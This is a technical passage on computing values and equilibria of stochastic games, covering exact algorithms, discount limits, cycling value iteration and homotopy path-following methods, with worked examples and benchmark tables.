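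The argument can fail without discounting. In a two-state counterexample, only player 2 has a choice. Staying in the current state costs 0, and moving to the other state costs 1. The strategies "end up in state 1" and "end up in state 2" both have a long-run average cost of 0, so the one-shot game has an equilibrium that mixes them equally. The translated strategy moves with probability one half in every round, so its expected cost is 0.5 per round.

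The main drawback is the size of the one-shot game. With three actions per state, each player has 243 pure stationary strategies in a game with five states and about 3.5 billion in one with 20. Raghavan therefore recommends a linear complementarity formulation, which avoids listing the strategies. In a linear complementarity problem, the unknowns come in nonnegative pairs, linear equations connect them, and at least one member of each pair must be zero. Here, one member is the probability of an action and the other is how much worse that action is than the best reply, so players use only best replies. Both are linear because player 1's condition involves only the current round and player 2's transitions do not depend on player 1.

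With 20 states and three actions per player, there are 160 pairs, because each state has six for the actions and two for the players' values. Lemke's algorithm solves problems of this kind by pivoting, but it can stop without a solution. Mohan and co-authors proved that adding 1 to every entry of the payoff part of the matrix makes the algorithm succeed here. The number of pivots can still be large. With one state and γ = 0, the problem is finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player one-shot game.

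### Additive games

In an additive game, each entry of a stage game is the sum of a part that depends on the row and a part that depends on the column. Each player can optimise their own part independently, so pure strategies are enough. Dutta and Das (2022), in *More on homotopy continuation method and discounted zero-sum stochastic game*, write these games as complementarity problems too, splitting each state's value into one contribution from each player.

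Additive games can also be converted to turn-based games. In each state, the transition probabilities must add up to one for every pair of actions, so the row player's part has the same total weight w whatever the action. The next state is therefore distributed as if the row player's action had determined it with probability w and the column player's action otherwise. Replacing each state with one state per player, and dividing each player's payoffs by that player's weight, gives a turn-based game with the same values. A player whose weight is zero affects only the current payoff and can choose the best action for it. The conversion at most doubles the number of states, so strategy iteration and the polynomial-time algorithm for perfect-information games that Kalai lists both apply.

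### Fox's fractional program

Fox's 1966 linear-fractional programming method also gives exact solutions, but for a problem with one player, no discounting, and rounds of varying length. The player wants the highest long-run reward per unit of time, so earning 6 in two hours is better than earning 10 in four.

Let x(s, a) be the long-run share of decisions in which the player takes action a in state s, r(s, a) the reward and τ(s, a) the average time until the next decision. If every strategy eventually visits every state, a fractional program for the problem is to maximise

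Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) / Σ τ(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for each s′, where the first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. The shares must also be nonnegative and add up to one. The constraint says that play enters each state as often as it leaves. Rescaling x so that the denominator equals one turns the problem into an ordinary linear program.

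This program cannot compute Nash equilibria in general, because it takes the rewards and transitions as given. With a second player, both would depend on that player's strategy, which would have to be a best response. The program also has no discount factor.

Aggarwal, Nair and Chandrasekaran (1980), in *Non-terminating stochastic ratio game*, extended the ratio problem to two players with opposed interests. They fix the column player's strategy and use Fox's method to find the row player's best ratio g and relative state values h. They then solve a matrix game in each state, with entries r − gτ + Σ P h(s′) − h(s), to get a new column strategy, and repeat both steps. The ratio falls towards the value of the game, and the solution is exact once every matrix game has value zero. The method is related to Hoffman and Karp's. It applies only to zero-sum games without discounting, and it assumes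 that play can get from any state to any other under every pair of strategies.

### Exact answers for unrestricted zero-sum games

A polynomial with integer coefficients and an interval that contains exactly one of its roots can give a finite, exact description of an irrational value. The value in the two-state example is the root of 3v² + 8v − 12 between 1 and 2. Every value of a zero-sum discounted game with rational data is a root of such a polynomial.

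*Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that every real algebraic number of degree m is the value of a game with one active state, m actions per player and rational data. One example has three actions per player and the value ∛3. Play in these games can end after any pair of actions, so Shapley's equivalence between stopping and discounting turns them into discounted games with the same values.

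Two exact algorithms for the general problem compute a fraction extremely close to the value, then use a method by Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász to recover the polynomial from it. This works if the fraction is accurate enough for the polynomial's degree and coefficient size, so both algorithms depend on bounds on these quantities.

Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, approximate the value by nested bisection:

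1. Guess a value z for the last state, and let the game end with a payment of z whenever play would move there.
2. Solve the remaining game, which has one state fewer, by the same procedure.
3. Use the resulting values and z to compute the value of the stage game in the last state.
4. If it is above z, the true value is higher than z, and if it is below, the true value is lower. Halve the range and repeat.

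In the two-state example, guessing 1 gives 1.05, so the value is above 1, and guessing 1.5 gives 1.19, so the value is below 1.5. Each further guess adds one binary digit of the value, whatever the discount factor.

The nesting makes the algorithm slow. A single wrong comparison would send the search into the wrong half, so each level must solve the level below accurately enough to settle every comparison. For a fixed number of states S, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and the number of digits in the data, but the exponent is O(S)^(S²). With five states and ignoring constants, the exponent is 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

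*New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2019) avoids the nesting by using the same method as the ratio game. To test whether a ratio exceeds z, it subtracts z times the denominator from the numerator and checks the sign. For any pair of pure stationary strategies, the payoff from a given starting state solves a linear system, so by Cramer's rule it is a ratio of two determinants, N/D. The algorithm builds a matrix with entries N − zD, with one row for each pure stationary strategy of the row player and one column for each of the column player's. Attia and Oliu-Barton had proved that the value of this matrix game decreases as z rises and equals zero exactly when z is the value of the stochastic game, so bisection on z finds that value.

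In the two-state example, dividing all entries by 0.5 leaves 3 − 0.5z and 1 − 0.5z on the diagonal and −z elsewhere. The value of this matrix game is zero when (3 − 0.5z)(1 − 0.5z) = z², which is the quadratic equation from the first section.

The running time is polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies, which is Aˢ for A actions in each of S states. This is much faster than the nested algorithm, but still exponential in the number of states. The table shows the size of the matrix for three actions.

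| | 5 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Pure stationary strategies per player | 243 | 3,486,784,401 |
| Entries in the matrix | 59,049 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Storage at eight bytes per entry | 0.5 megabytes | about 97 million terabytes |

Oliu-Barton suggests that the improvement could lead to practical ways of solving stochastic games. This is plausible for approximating the values of games with very few states. With five states, 20 halvings find the value to within a millionth of the payoff range, in units of payoff per round. To find the exact value when γ = 0.9 and all payoffs and probabilities are multiples of 0.1, the proven bounds require about 45 million binary digits before the polynomial can be recovered. This takes about 45 million halvings, each of which requires solving a 243-by-243 matrix game with very long numbers. With 20 states, the matrix is too large even to store,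 whereas Newton's method approximates the values of games with hundreds of states in seconds.

### The limit as the discount factor approaches one

Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the normalised value, 1 − γ times the discounted value, converges as γ approaches one. Mertens and Neyman proved that the limit is the value of the game with long-run average payoffs. One can therefore compute the limit value by solving a discounted game with γ close to one, though γ may have to be extremely close.

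A game with one active state shows why. The row player receives 1 in every round after reaching "win" and 0 otherwise.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | go to "win" | stay |
| Row 2 | go to "lose" | go to "win" |

The normalised value satisfies v = γ/(2 − v), so v = 1 − √(1 − γ). This tends to 1 as γ → 1, but it is within 0.001 of 1 only when 1 − γ is at most a millionth. Row 2 is risky, so a patient row player uses it with probability only about √(1 − γ) and otherwise waits. Play can therefore last so long that some wins come after even a long horizon.

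Chaining such states makes the problem much worse. Suppose the row player must succeed in k states in a row, and "stay" returns play to the first. The distance from the limit is then roughly the 2ᵏ-th root of 1 − γ. With ten states, coming within 0.1 of the limit requires 1 − γ to be about 10⁻¹⁰²⁴.

Oliu-Barton gives a discount factor that is always close enough to 1. For five states, three actions, data in multiples of 0.1 and an error of about 0.001, it has about 25,600 nines after the decimal point, and for 20 states it has about 3.7 trillion. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it isn't wildly pessimistic, because in some games 1 − γ is still too large with A^(S/2) binary digits. In turn-based games with deterministic transitions, the required horizon is at most exponential, so γ needs only a polynomial number of digits.

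Methods that follow the horizon round by round fare badly here. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-Discounted and Parity Objectives*, cite a doubly exponential lower bound for value iteration and strategy iteration on games in which one player tries to reach a target. Their own results concern a more general limit, in which states can have different discount factors that approach one in a given order. For d discount factors, S states, A actions, B-bit data and an error of ε, they reduce the time for approximating the limit value

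- from 2 to the power O(2ᵈA²S + log(1/ε) + log B)
- to 2 to the power O(Sd log A + log B + log log(1/ε)).

With one discount factor, 20 states and three actions, the main term falls from 2³⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁰⁸) to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion), ignoring the constants hidden in the exponents. The new bound is again polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies.

They also place the approximation problem in TFNP[NP], the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions a polynomial-time program can check using a solver for NP problems. The previous bound for several discount factors was EXPSPACE, which allows exponential memory. Earlier work had already shown membership in TFNP[NP] for a single discount factor.

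Deciding exactly whether the limit value reaches a given threshold may be harder than approximating it. Asadi and colleagues note that this decision is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number. The sum and the whole number can agree to very many digits without being equal, and in 2024 researchers still did not know whether this comparison problem is in NP.

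## Games that are not zero-sum: backward induction, stage-game iteration and optimisation

Repeated sweeps converge in a zero-sum game because a small error in the estimated future values causes only a small error in the value of each stage game. In a general-sum game, the resulting error can be large. Suppose that in some state two players each choose A or B. They receive 3 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a program needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the one with the larger total. An extra 0.001 on either outcome then settles the choice, and player 1's value jumps by 2. A rule that favours player 1 causes similar jumps in player 2's value. The update is therefore not a contraction, however small the discount factor.

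### Backward induction over a finite horizon

If the game has a known last round, there are no future values to guess. Kearns, Mansour and Singh, in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2000), compute an equilibrium by working backwards with a fixed selection rule, which is any procedure that returns one Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game:

1. For the last round, apply the rule to the one-shot game at each state, and record the strategies and each player's payoff.
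2. For the round before, build the stage games with the recorded payoffs as the values of the next state, and apply the rule again.
3. Repeat until T rounds are covered.

The result is an equilibrium of the T-round game from every starting state, whatever the rule. If it is an equilibrium for the last T − 1 rounds, no player can gain by deviating after the first round. The payoffs in the first round's stage game are then the true total payoffs for each joint action, so at an equilibrium of that stage game no player can gain by deviating in the first round either. Kearns and colleagues prove this for undiscounted payoffs, but the argument also works with discounting.

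To use the result in an infinite game, let the players follow it for T rounds and then do anything. If every payoff lies between 0 and R, all payoffs after round T are together worth at most γᵀR/(1 − γ) at the start, so no deviation can gain more than that. An ε-equilibrium therefore needs

T ≥ ln(R/((1 − γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ).

The table gives the computation required for R = 1 and ε = 0.01 in a two-player game with 100 states and three actions per player.

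| γ | Rounds | One-shot games to solve | Probabilities to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 6,600 | 39,600 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 91,700 | 550,200 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 1,150,800 | 6.9 million |

Building the stage games takes 2·S²·A² multiplications per round, so the total time to build them is quadratic in the number of states and linear in the horizon. It grows exponentially with the number of players. These counts treat the selection rule as a single step, although finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game can take exponential time.

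The main drawback is that the strategies depend on the round number. A stationary strategy profile for the same game has only 600 probabilities. The guarantee also applies only from the start, and by round T a player may be able to gain far more than ε by deviating. If the players replanned in every round with a fresh horizon of T, they would always use the first-round strategies, so their profile would be stationary. Infinite-horizon value iteration does this, but it can fail in general-sum games.

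### Value iteration that never settles

Kearns and colleagues report a counterexample in which, for any fixed selection rule, infinitely many sweeps produce strategies that are not even approximately an equilibrium. A game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, is small enough to show how this happens. It is turn-based, has no random transitions, and uses γ = 3/4:

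| State | Who moves | Action | Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 0, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 0, 0 | 1 |

No pure stationary profile is an equilibrium, because the players' best responses cycle. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, and then player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, and so player 2 prefers to keep again. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player's value is then 4 in the state where that player moves and 16/3 in the other state.

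Starting from zero, value iteration soon falls into a pattern that repeats every five sweeps. The last column shows the most a player could gain by deviating, from any starting state, if the players used that sweep's actions in every round.

| Sweep | State 1 | State 2 | Player 1's value in state 1 | Player 2's value in state 2 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Keep | Keep | 5.59 | 4.49 | 5 |
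| 101 | Keep | Keep | 5.19 | 4.37 | 5 |
| 102 | Send | Keep | 6.10 | 4.28 | 1.14 |
| 103 | Send | Send | 6.82 | 4.71 | 4 |
| 104 | Keep | Send | 6.12 | 4.66 | 4 |

Sweep 105 repeats sweep 100, so more sweeps do not help. Even if the run stops at the best sweep, a player can still gain more than 1 by deviating. A better selection rule would not help either, because no ties arise during the run and each stage game has only one sensible choice.

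A deeper obstacle is that the values of the actions do not contain enough information to recover player 2's equilibrium strategy, as Zinkevich and colleagues prove. In the stationary equilibrium, player 2's two actions are worth the same to player 2, so player 2's stage game does not determine the probability of sending. That probability is 5/12 because it has to make player 1 indifferent in the other state. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) gives a family of examples. Adding 1 to player 1's payoffs for "send" in state 1 and "keep" in state 2 leaves the equilibrium value of every action unchanged for both players, but player 2 now has to send with probability 3/4. A method that derives strategies from action values alone therefore cannot solve both games correctly.

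### Cyclic equilibria

The repeating pattern is also an equilibrium, but a cyclic one. The actions from sweep n are the right ones when n rounds remain, so the players should go through the table from bottom to top and then start again. They only need to agree on which step of the cycle they are in. If play starts in state 1 with the actions from sweep 103, player 1 sends, player 2 keeps for three rounds and then sends, and the cycle repeats. Every action is a best response given what will follow. Player 1 gets about 6.82 and player 2 about 6.21, compared with 4 and 5.33 in the stationary equilibrium.

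Zinkevich and colleagues call such a profile a cyclic equilibrium. To look for one, a program compares the latest values with those from earlier sweeps. If the latest values are within d of those from k sweeps ago, the players can cycle through the strategies from the last k sweeps in reverse order, and no player can gain more than 2γd/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. With k = 1, this is a test for a stationary equilibrium.

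The discount factor can determine whether cycling is necessary. In a second game, from Greenwald and colleagues, player A can end the game with payoffs of 1 to A and −2 to B, or pass the move to B. B can end it with payoffs of 2 to A and −1 to B, or pass the move back. Passing pays nothing. For γ below 1/2, the game has an equilibrium in which A ends the game and B passes. Above 1/2 there is no pure stationary equilibrium, because B would rather end the game immediately than wait for A to end it, and A would then rather wait for B. At γ = 2/3 there is a pure cyclic equilibrium with four steps.

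Zinkevich and colleagues also tested random games with γ = 0.75 and deterministic transitions. They generated 1,000 turn-based games for each combination of 2 to 5 states and 2 to 10 actions. Nearly half of the games where value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium had no pure stationary equilibrium; in the rest, value iteration missed one. Value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of games. They also tested games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions. In 26% of these, none of eight selection rules led to a stationary equilibrium, though one of the rules found a cycle about 99% of the time. That rule selects correlated equilibria, in which a referee recommends actions to the players, so the cycles it finds need not be Nash equilibria. Failures to find a stationary equilibrium became more common as the number of states grew, because larger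 games have more places for a cycle to start.

### Iterating best responses

Economists who study competition between firms usually want a stationary equilibrium, and many look for one by iteration despite these failures. The standard reference is *Computing Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria* (Pakes and McGuire, 1992; journal version 1994). In a typical version, each sweep finds every firm's best choice in every state, given the values and the rivals' strategies from the previous sweep, and then updates those values and strategies. No step solves for a Nash equilibrium, but if the strategies stop changing, they form one, because each is a best response to the others.

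Suppose each player in the two-state game above fully solves the MDP created by the other's last strategy. Starting from "keep" and "keep", the players move to "send" and "keep", then "send" and "send", then "keep" and "send", and back to the start. The usual remedy is damping, which moves each strategy only a fraction α of the way to the best response. The table shows the final probability that player 1 sends; the equilibrium value is 0.67.

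| α | Steps in the cycle | Range of player 1's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.23 to 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

Damping shrinks the cycle but does not remove it, because a best response jumps from one action to the other no matter how close the players are to equilibrium. Heavy damping (a small α) also makes every change small, so a stopping test based only on the size of the changes may be met even though play has not converged.

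Iteration works better when choices vary smoothly, for example when firms choose how much to invest or face random private costs. Suppose that near an equilibrium each undamped step multiplies a small error by λ. A damped step then multiplies it by 1 − α + αλ. If λ = −1.5, the undamped iteration overshoots by more each time, but α = 0.5 reduces the factor to −0.25. If λ = 1.5, the factor is 1 + 0.5α, which exceeds one for every α > 0, so the iteration drifts away from that equilibrium however much it is damped, though it may still reach another.

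Kasahara and Shimotsu (2008), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models with a Fixed Point Constraint*, find the same problem when estimating such models from data. The standard iterative estimator may not converge unless the update is a contraction near the solution, so they propose modified versions. Aguirregabiria and Marcoux, in *Imposing Equilibrium Restrictions in the Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, compare iteration with constrained optimisation, which treats the equilibrium conditions as constraints. Optimisation guarantees convergence from a good enough starting point, but it needs a very large matrix of derivatives. A game with 1,000 states, two players and three actions has 8,000 unknowns, so a full matrix would have about 64 million entries. For games with too many states to update them all, Pakes and McGuire later developed a version of their algorithm that updates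 only the states visited in a simulation.

### A nonlinear program with a known minimum

Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, write the whole equilibrium problem as one optimisation. The unknowns are a value vᵢ(s) for every player and state, and the action probabilities x. The program minimises

Σᵢ Σₛ [ vᵢ(s) − rᵢ(s, x) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, x) vᵢ(s′) ]

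subject to

vᵢ(s) ≥ rᵢ(s, a, x₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, x₋ᵢ) vᵢ(s′)

for every player i, state s and action a of that player, where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' probabilities. The probabilities must be nonnegative and add up to one for each player in each state.

The constraints make vᵢ(s) at least as high as the payoff from any action. Each bracket averages the gap between vᵢ(s) and these payoffs over the actions player i uses, so it cannot be negative. The objective is zero exactly when every player uses only actions that attain the maximum. This is the Bellman equation for a best response, so the points where the objective is zero are exactly the stationary equilibria. Mangasarian and Stone used the same idea for one-shot games in 1964.

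If a solver stops at a feasible point with objective ω, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium with ε at most ω/(1 − γ). Guaranteeing ε = 0.01 at γ = 0.999 therefore requires an objective of at most 0.00001. For 100 states, two players and three actions, the program has 800 unknowns, 600 inequalities and 200 equations, whatever the value of γ. Each evaluation of the objective has to average over all joint actions.

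The difficulty is that the objective contains products of different players' probabilities, so a solver that only moves downhill can get stuck at a local minimum. A game with one state, which play never leaves, is enough to show this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Row 1 is always better than row 2, and the only equilibrium is row 1 with column 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of row 1 and column 1. With the values set as low as the constraints allow, the objective is

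(1 − p)(1 + q) + 2p(1 − q) = 1 + p + q − 3pq.

The objective is zero at the equilibrium, p = q = 1. At the false solution, p = q = 0, it is 1, and any small increase in p or q raises it, so this point is a local minimum. Using row 1 slightly more helps the row player less than it increases the column player's regret at not choosing column 1. Descent solvers that start with p = q reach the equilibrium if they start above 1/3 and the false solution if they start below. At γ = 0.9, the row player could gain 10 at the false solution, which equals the limit ω/(1 − γ).

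A solver can detect this failure because the true minimum is known to be zero. If it stops at an objective value too far above zero, it can restart from another point. There is no limit on how many restarts it will need, whereas path-following methods are guaranteed to converge for almost all games.

### Fictitious play with policy evaluation

Another approach solves the stage games approximately and then evaluates the resulting strategies exactly. *Parallel Algorithm for Approximating Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Stochastic Games* (Ganzfried, Laughlin and Morefield, 2019) repeats the steps of Newton's method for zero-sum games in an outer loop, but solves the stage games by fictitious play. The stage games can be solved independently, so d processor cores make that part about d times as fast.

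Fictitious play may not converge when there are more than two players, and the outer loop may not converge either. In the two-state game above, where every stage game is trivial, the outer loop cycles through the four pure profiles. If the strategies do converge, they converge to an equilibrium. Ganzfried and colleagues measure how close a profile is to equilibrium by solving one MDP per player with the other players' strategies fixed.

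The test game is a naval confrontation between one "blue" ship and three "red" vessels, each with 7 to 10 actions. The state is the accumulated level of hostility, and with a threshold of 300 there are 303 states, including the final ones. The payoff is 100 for winning and −100 for losing, and every player gets −200 if hostility reaches the threshold. The computation ran for 25 rounds of the outer loop on six cores of a laptop. With 1,000 steps of fictitious play per stage game, the largest possible gain from deviating fell to about 0.25, and with more steps it fell to about 0.01. The gain did not fall steadily. In some runs it rose above 20 in round 6 and above 25 in round 13, so stopping early could have given very poor strategies.

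Ganzfried and colleagues report the number of rounds instead of running times. With 50,000 steps per stage game, 25 rounds take about 375 million steps, and each step may require going through at least 7⁴ = 2,401 joint actions. A fifth player with seven actions would multiply the number of joint actions by seven.

The result is encouraging, but the game is easier to solve than one might expect with four players. It has no discounting, and play never returns to an earlier state because every action raises hostility. Errors therefore cannot circulate between states as they do in the two-state game. Ganzfried and colleagues point out that backward induction would also work. A variant that updates values one round at a time did not converge in the test, although 25 rounds may have been too few, because a cautious confrontation can last longer than that.

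### Timings from PRISM-games

PRISM-games, a program for checking what players in a probabilistic system can achieve, applies value iteration with a selection rule to much larger games. For two players or coalitions, it finds all equilibria of the stage game at every state and selects one with the highest total payoff. For more players, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes an implementation that goes through the possible supports (the sets of actions that each player uses with positive probability) and passes each case to general-purpose solvers.

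In one benchmark, two robots cross a grid in opposite directions, with at most three actions each. The general-sum task minimises the robots' total expected number of steps, and the zero-sum task minimises one robot's steps while the other tries to obstruct it. The times below are for value iteration in version 3.0 on a 2.1 GHz Xeon processor.

| Grid | States | Zero-sum (seconds) | General-sum (seconds) |
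|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 226 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 × 8 | 3,970 | 4.1 | 10.3 |
| 12 × 12 | 20,450 | 23.2 | 227.7 |
| 16 × 16 | 65,026 | 96.5 | 3,272 |

The general-sum task took 34 times as long as the zero-sum one on the largest grid, although it needed only 28 sweeps. The program could solve general-sum games with tens of thousands of states within two hours if the players had real choices in almost every state, compared with hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum games. It solved a general-sum game with 3.3 million states in about 47 minutes, but most of those states had only one action.

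The number of actions affects running time even more than the number of states. With 16 actions per player there are about 4.3 billion pairs of supports. Finding all equilibria of a single random one-shot game took 0.4 seconds with 8 actions per player, 46 seconds with 12 and 40 minutes with 16.

These benchmarks have no discount factor. Players collect payoffs until they reach a goal, which they must reach with certainty. Value iteration can still cycle under this condition. It produces the same five-sweep pattern if the two-state game ends with probability 1/4 after each round instead of being discounted. The program also stops when successive values are close, which does not bound the error, so a separate calculation of the largest possible gain is essential. The calculated gain was zero in every benchmark with no limit on the number of rounds.

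## Path-following solvers for any number of players

Path-following methods, also called homotopy methods, start from an artificial game with an obvious equilibrium, gradually change it into the game of interest, and track the equilibrium as it moves. Staying close to a known solution helps them avoid two problems of other methods, since iterating from a guess can cycle and an optimiser can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Path-following methods work for any number of players, and several provably lead to a stationary equilibrium in every finite discounted game.

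### The principle

The vector x contains all S·n·(A + 1) unknowns, which are the action probabilities and the values. A path-following method adds a variable t to the equilibrium conditions and writes them as a system H(x, t) = 0, with as many equations as x has entries. At t = 0 the system has a single, known solution, and at t = 1 its solutions are equilibria of the game. Because there is one more unknown than there are equations, the solutions normally form curves. The solver follows the curve that starts at the known solution.

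The discount factor itself can play the role of t. Take the two-state game from the previous section on which value iteration cycles. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and each can "keep" or "send". Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 send. The equilibrium moves as follows when γ rises from 0 to 3/4:

- Below γ = 1/3, both players keep.
- At γ = 1/3, p rises from 0 to 1 while γ stands still.
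- Between 1/3 and 1/2, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps.
- At γ = 1/2, q rises from 0 to 1/4 while γ stands still.
- Above 1/2, both players mix, with p = 1/(2γ) and q = (3γ − 1)/(4γ).

At γ = 3/4 this gives the stationary equilibrium, p = 2/3 and q = 5/12.

The path is connected, but it has corners. While a player uses only one action, that player's equation sets the probability of the other action to zero. Once the player mixes, the equation requires both actions to have the same value. A solver has to detect every corner and switch equations there. It must also handle stretches where γ stays constant, because the strategies would jump if it simply raised γ in small steps.

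### Rounding off the corners

Logarithms remove the corners. Suppose that in each state a player maximises

t · (expected payoff in the stage game) + (1 − t) · Σ ln xₐ,

where xₐ are the player's own action probabilities. The logarithm of a probability falls to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so every action keeps a positive probability as long as t is below 1. The path therefore never touches the boundary of the strategy space, and the same equations hold all the way along it. The logarithm is also strictly concave, which gives each player exactly one best reply. That reply changes smoothly with the other players' strategies instead of jumping from one action to another.

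In the two-state game with γ = 3/4, the conditions for a maximum are

t(5 − 12q)/K = (1 − t)(1/(1 − p) − 1/p),
t(6p − 4)/K = (1 − t)(1/(1 − q) − 1/q),

with K = 1 + 3p + 3q. The fractions (5 − 12q)/K and (6p − 4)/K are what players 1 and 2 gain by sending once instead of keeping. At t = 0 the payoffs drop out and both players choose each action with probability 1/2. The table follows the solution from there to the equilibrium. The last column gives the most a player could gain in the actual game by deviating from these strategies.

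| t | p | q | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.482 | 0.464 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.509 | 0.409 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.597 | 0.387 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.661 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0 |

Stopping at t = 0.5 is useless because the strategies there are slightly worse than the starting point. Near the end of the path, the amount a player can gain by deviating shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. On any path of this form, a player can gain at most A(1 − t)/t by changing action for one round, and therefore at most A(1 − t)/(t(1 − γ)) over the whole game. With A = 3 actions and γ = 0.999, guaranteeing a gain below 0.01 requires 1 − t to be about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

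### One predictor–corrector step

Solvers follow the curve in short steps:

1. Compute the derivatives of H at the current point and solve a linear system for the direction of the curve.
2. Move a chosen distance in that direction. This is the predictor.
3. Return to the curve with a few iterations of Newton's method. This is the corrector.
4. Lengthen the next step if the corrector succeeded easily. If it failed, go back and try a shorter step.

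At the start of the path above, p and q both fall at a rate of 1/32 per unit of t. A step to t = 0.5 therefore predicts 0.4844 for both. One Newton iteration with t held at 0.5 corrects this to p = 0.4814 and q = 0.4639, and a second gives 0.4815 and 0.4640, both accurate to four digits.

The default settings in *numerical homotopy tracking options* for the computer algebra system Macaulay2 are typical of step-size control. The corrector runs for at most three iterations to bring the relative error below one millionth. After four successes in a row, the step size doubles. A long step saves work on a straight stretch of the curve, but it can also land near a different curve, and the corrector then converges to the wrong one without an error message.

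### Turning points

t does not always increase along the path. An example is the stag hunt, a one-shot game that sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium* also uses. Two players each choose stag or hare. Each receives 10 if both choose stag and 5 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chooses hare gets 8 and the other gets 1. Stag is the better choice if the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3.

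Suppose the players begin with a shared prior, a belief that the other chooses stag with probability r. As t rises, they give weight t to the other's actual strategy p and 1 − t to the prior. With a logarithmic term of weight 1 − t, the equation for p is

6(tp + (1 − t)r) − 4 = (1 − t)(1/(1 − p) − 1/p).

For r = 0.91, the path starts at p = 0.66. While p falls steadily to 0, t rises to 0.612, drops back to 0.589 and then rises to 1. A program that only increases t cannot continue past t = 0.612, because the solution it was following ceases to exist there. That solution is at p = 0.62, and the nearest remaining one is far away, at p = 0.28.

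Path-following solvers avoid this by measuring progress by arc length, the distance along the curve, and treating t as another unknown. The supplement to the logarithmic tracing paper by Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (discussed below) gives a formula for the direction of travel. Each component is, up to sign, the determinant of the derivative matrix with one column removed. The signs follow a fixed pattern, so the solver keeps moving forward through a turning point instead of doubling back.

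### Why the path reaches an equilibrium

The convergence proofs show that if the derivative matrix has full rank everywhere on the curve, the curve must reach t = 1, where the solution is an equilibrium. Full rank prevents the curve from splitting or stopping between t = 0 and t = 1. The curve cannot return to t = 0, because the start is the only solution there and the curve leaves it just once. It cannot diverge to infinity, because probabilities and discounted values are bounded.

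The methods differ in how they handle the rank condition. It holds for generic games, meaning all games outside a set of measure zero, so random payoffs satisfy it with probability one. But the games people write down often fall in this set, because they contain exact ties and many zeros. Methods that work for all games add their own parameters, such as a separate weight for each logarithm. For any given game, almost every choice of these parameters gives a curve without singular points. If one choice fails, the user can try another without changing the game.

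### Five constructions

In 2004, Herings and Peeters published the first globally convergent method for computing stationary equilibria of general stochastic games. Their linear tracing procedure extends Harsanyi and Selten's idea for choosing among equilibria. Each player starts with the best response to a prior about the others' strategies, and the procedure then shifts weight from the prior to the strategies the others actually use. Payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so the path has corners, as does the path traced by raising γ. A change of variables can remove the corners but adds computation. Finding the starting strategies also requires solving one MDP per player.

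In *Global Newton Method for Stochastic Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2008) extended their method for one-shot games. The method adds bonuses to the players' payoffs that are large enough to make the equilibrium obvious, then withdraws them. The path it follows also consists of smooth pieces.

*Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) presents a method that starts with all actions equally likely and gradually makes players favor those with higher payoffs. Each action's probability is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's payoff in the stage game and λ is 0 at the start. At λ = 1, an action whose payoff is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. As λ grows without limit, the probabilities of all but the best actions approach zero, though they stay positive along the way. The method always starts from the same point,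 so it selects one particular equilibrium for each game.

The method in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Dang, Herings and Li, 2022) can start from any strategy profile that gives every action a positive probability. It multiplies all payoffs, including future ones, by 1 − w and adds logarithms with weight w², where w is the weight on the artificial game and falls from 1 to 0. At w = 1 the solution is the chosen profile, with every value equal to 1, so there is no initial problem to solve.

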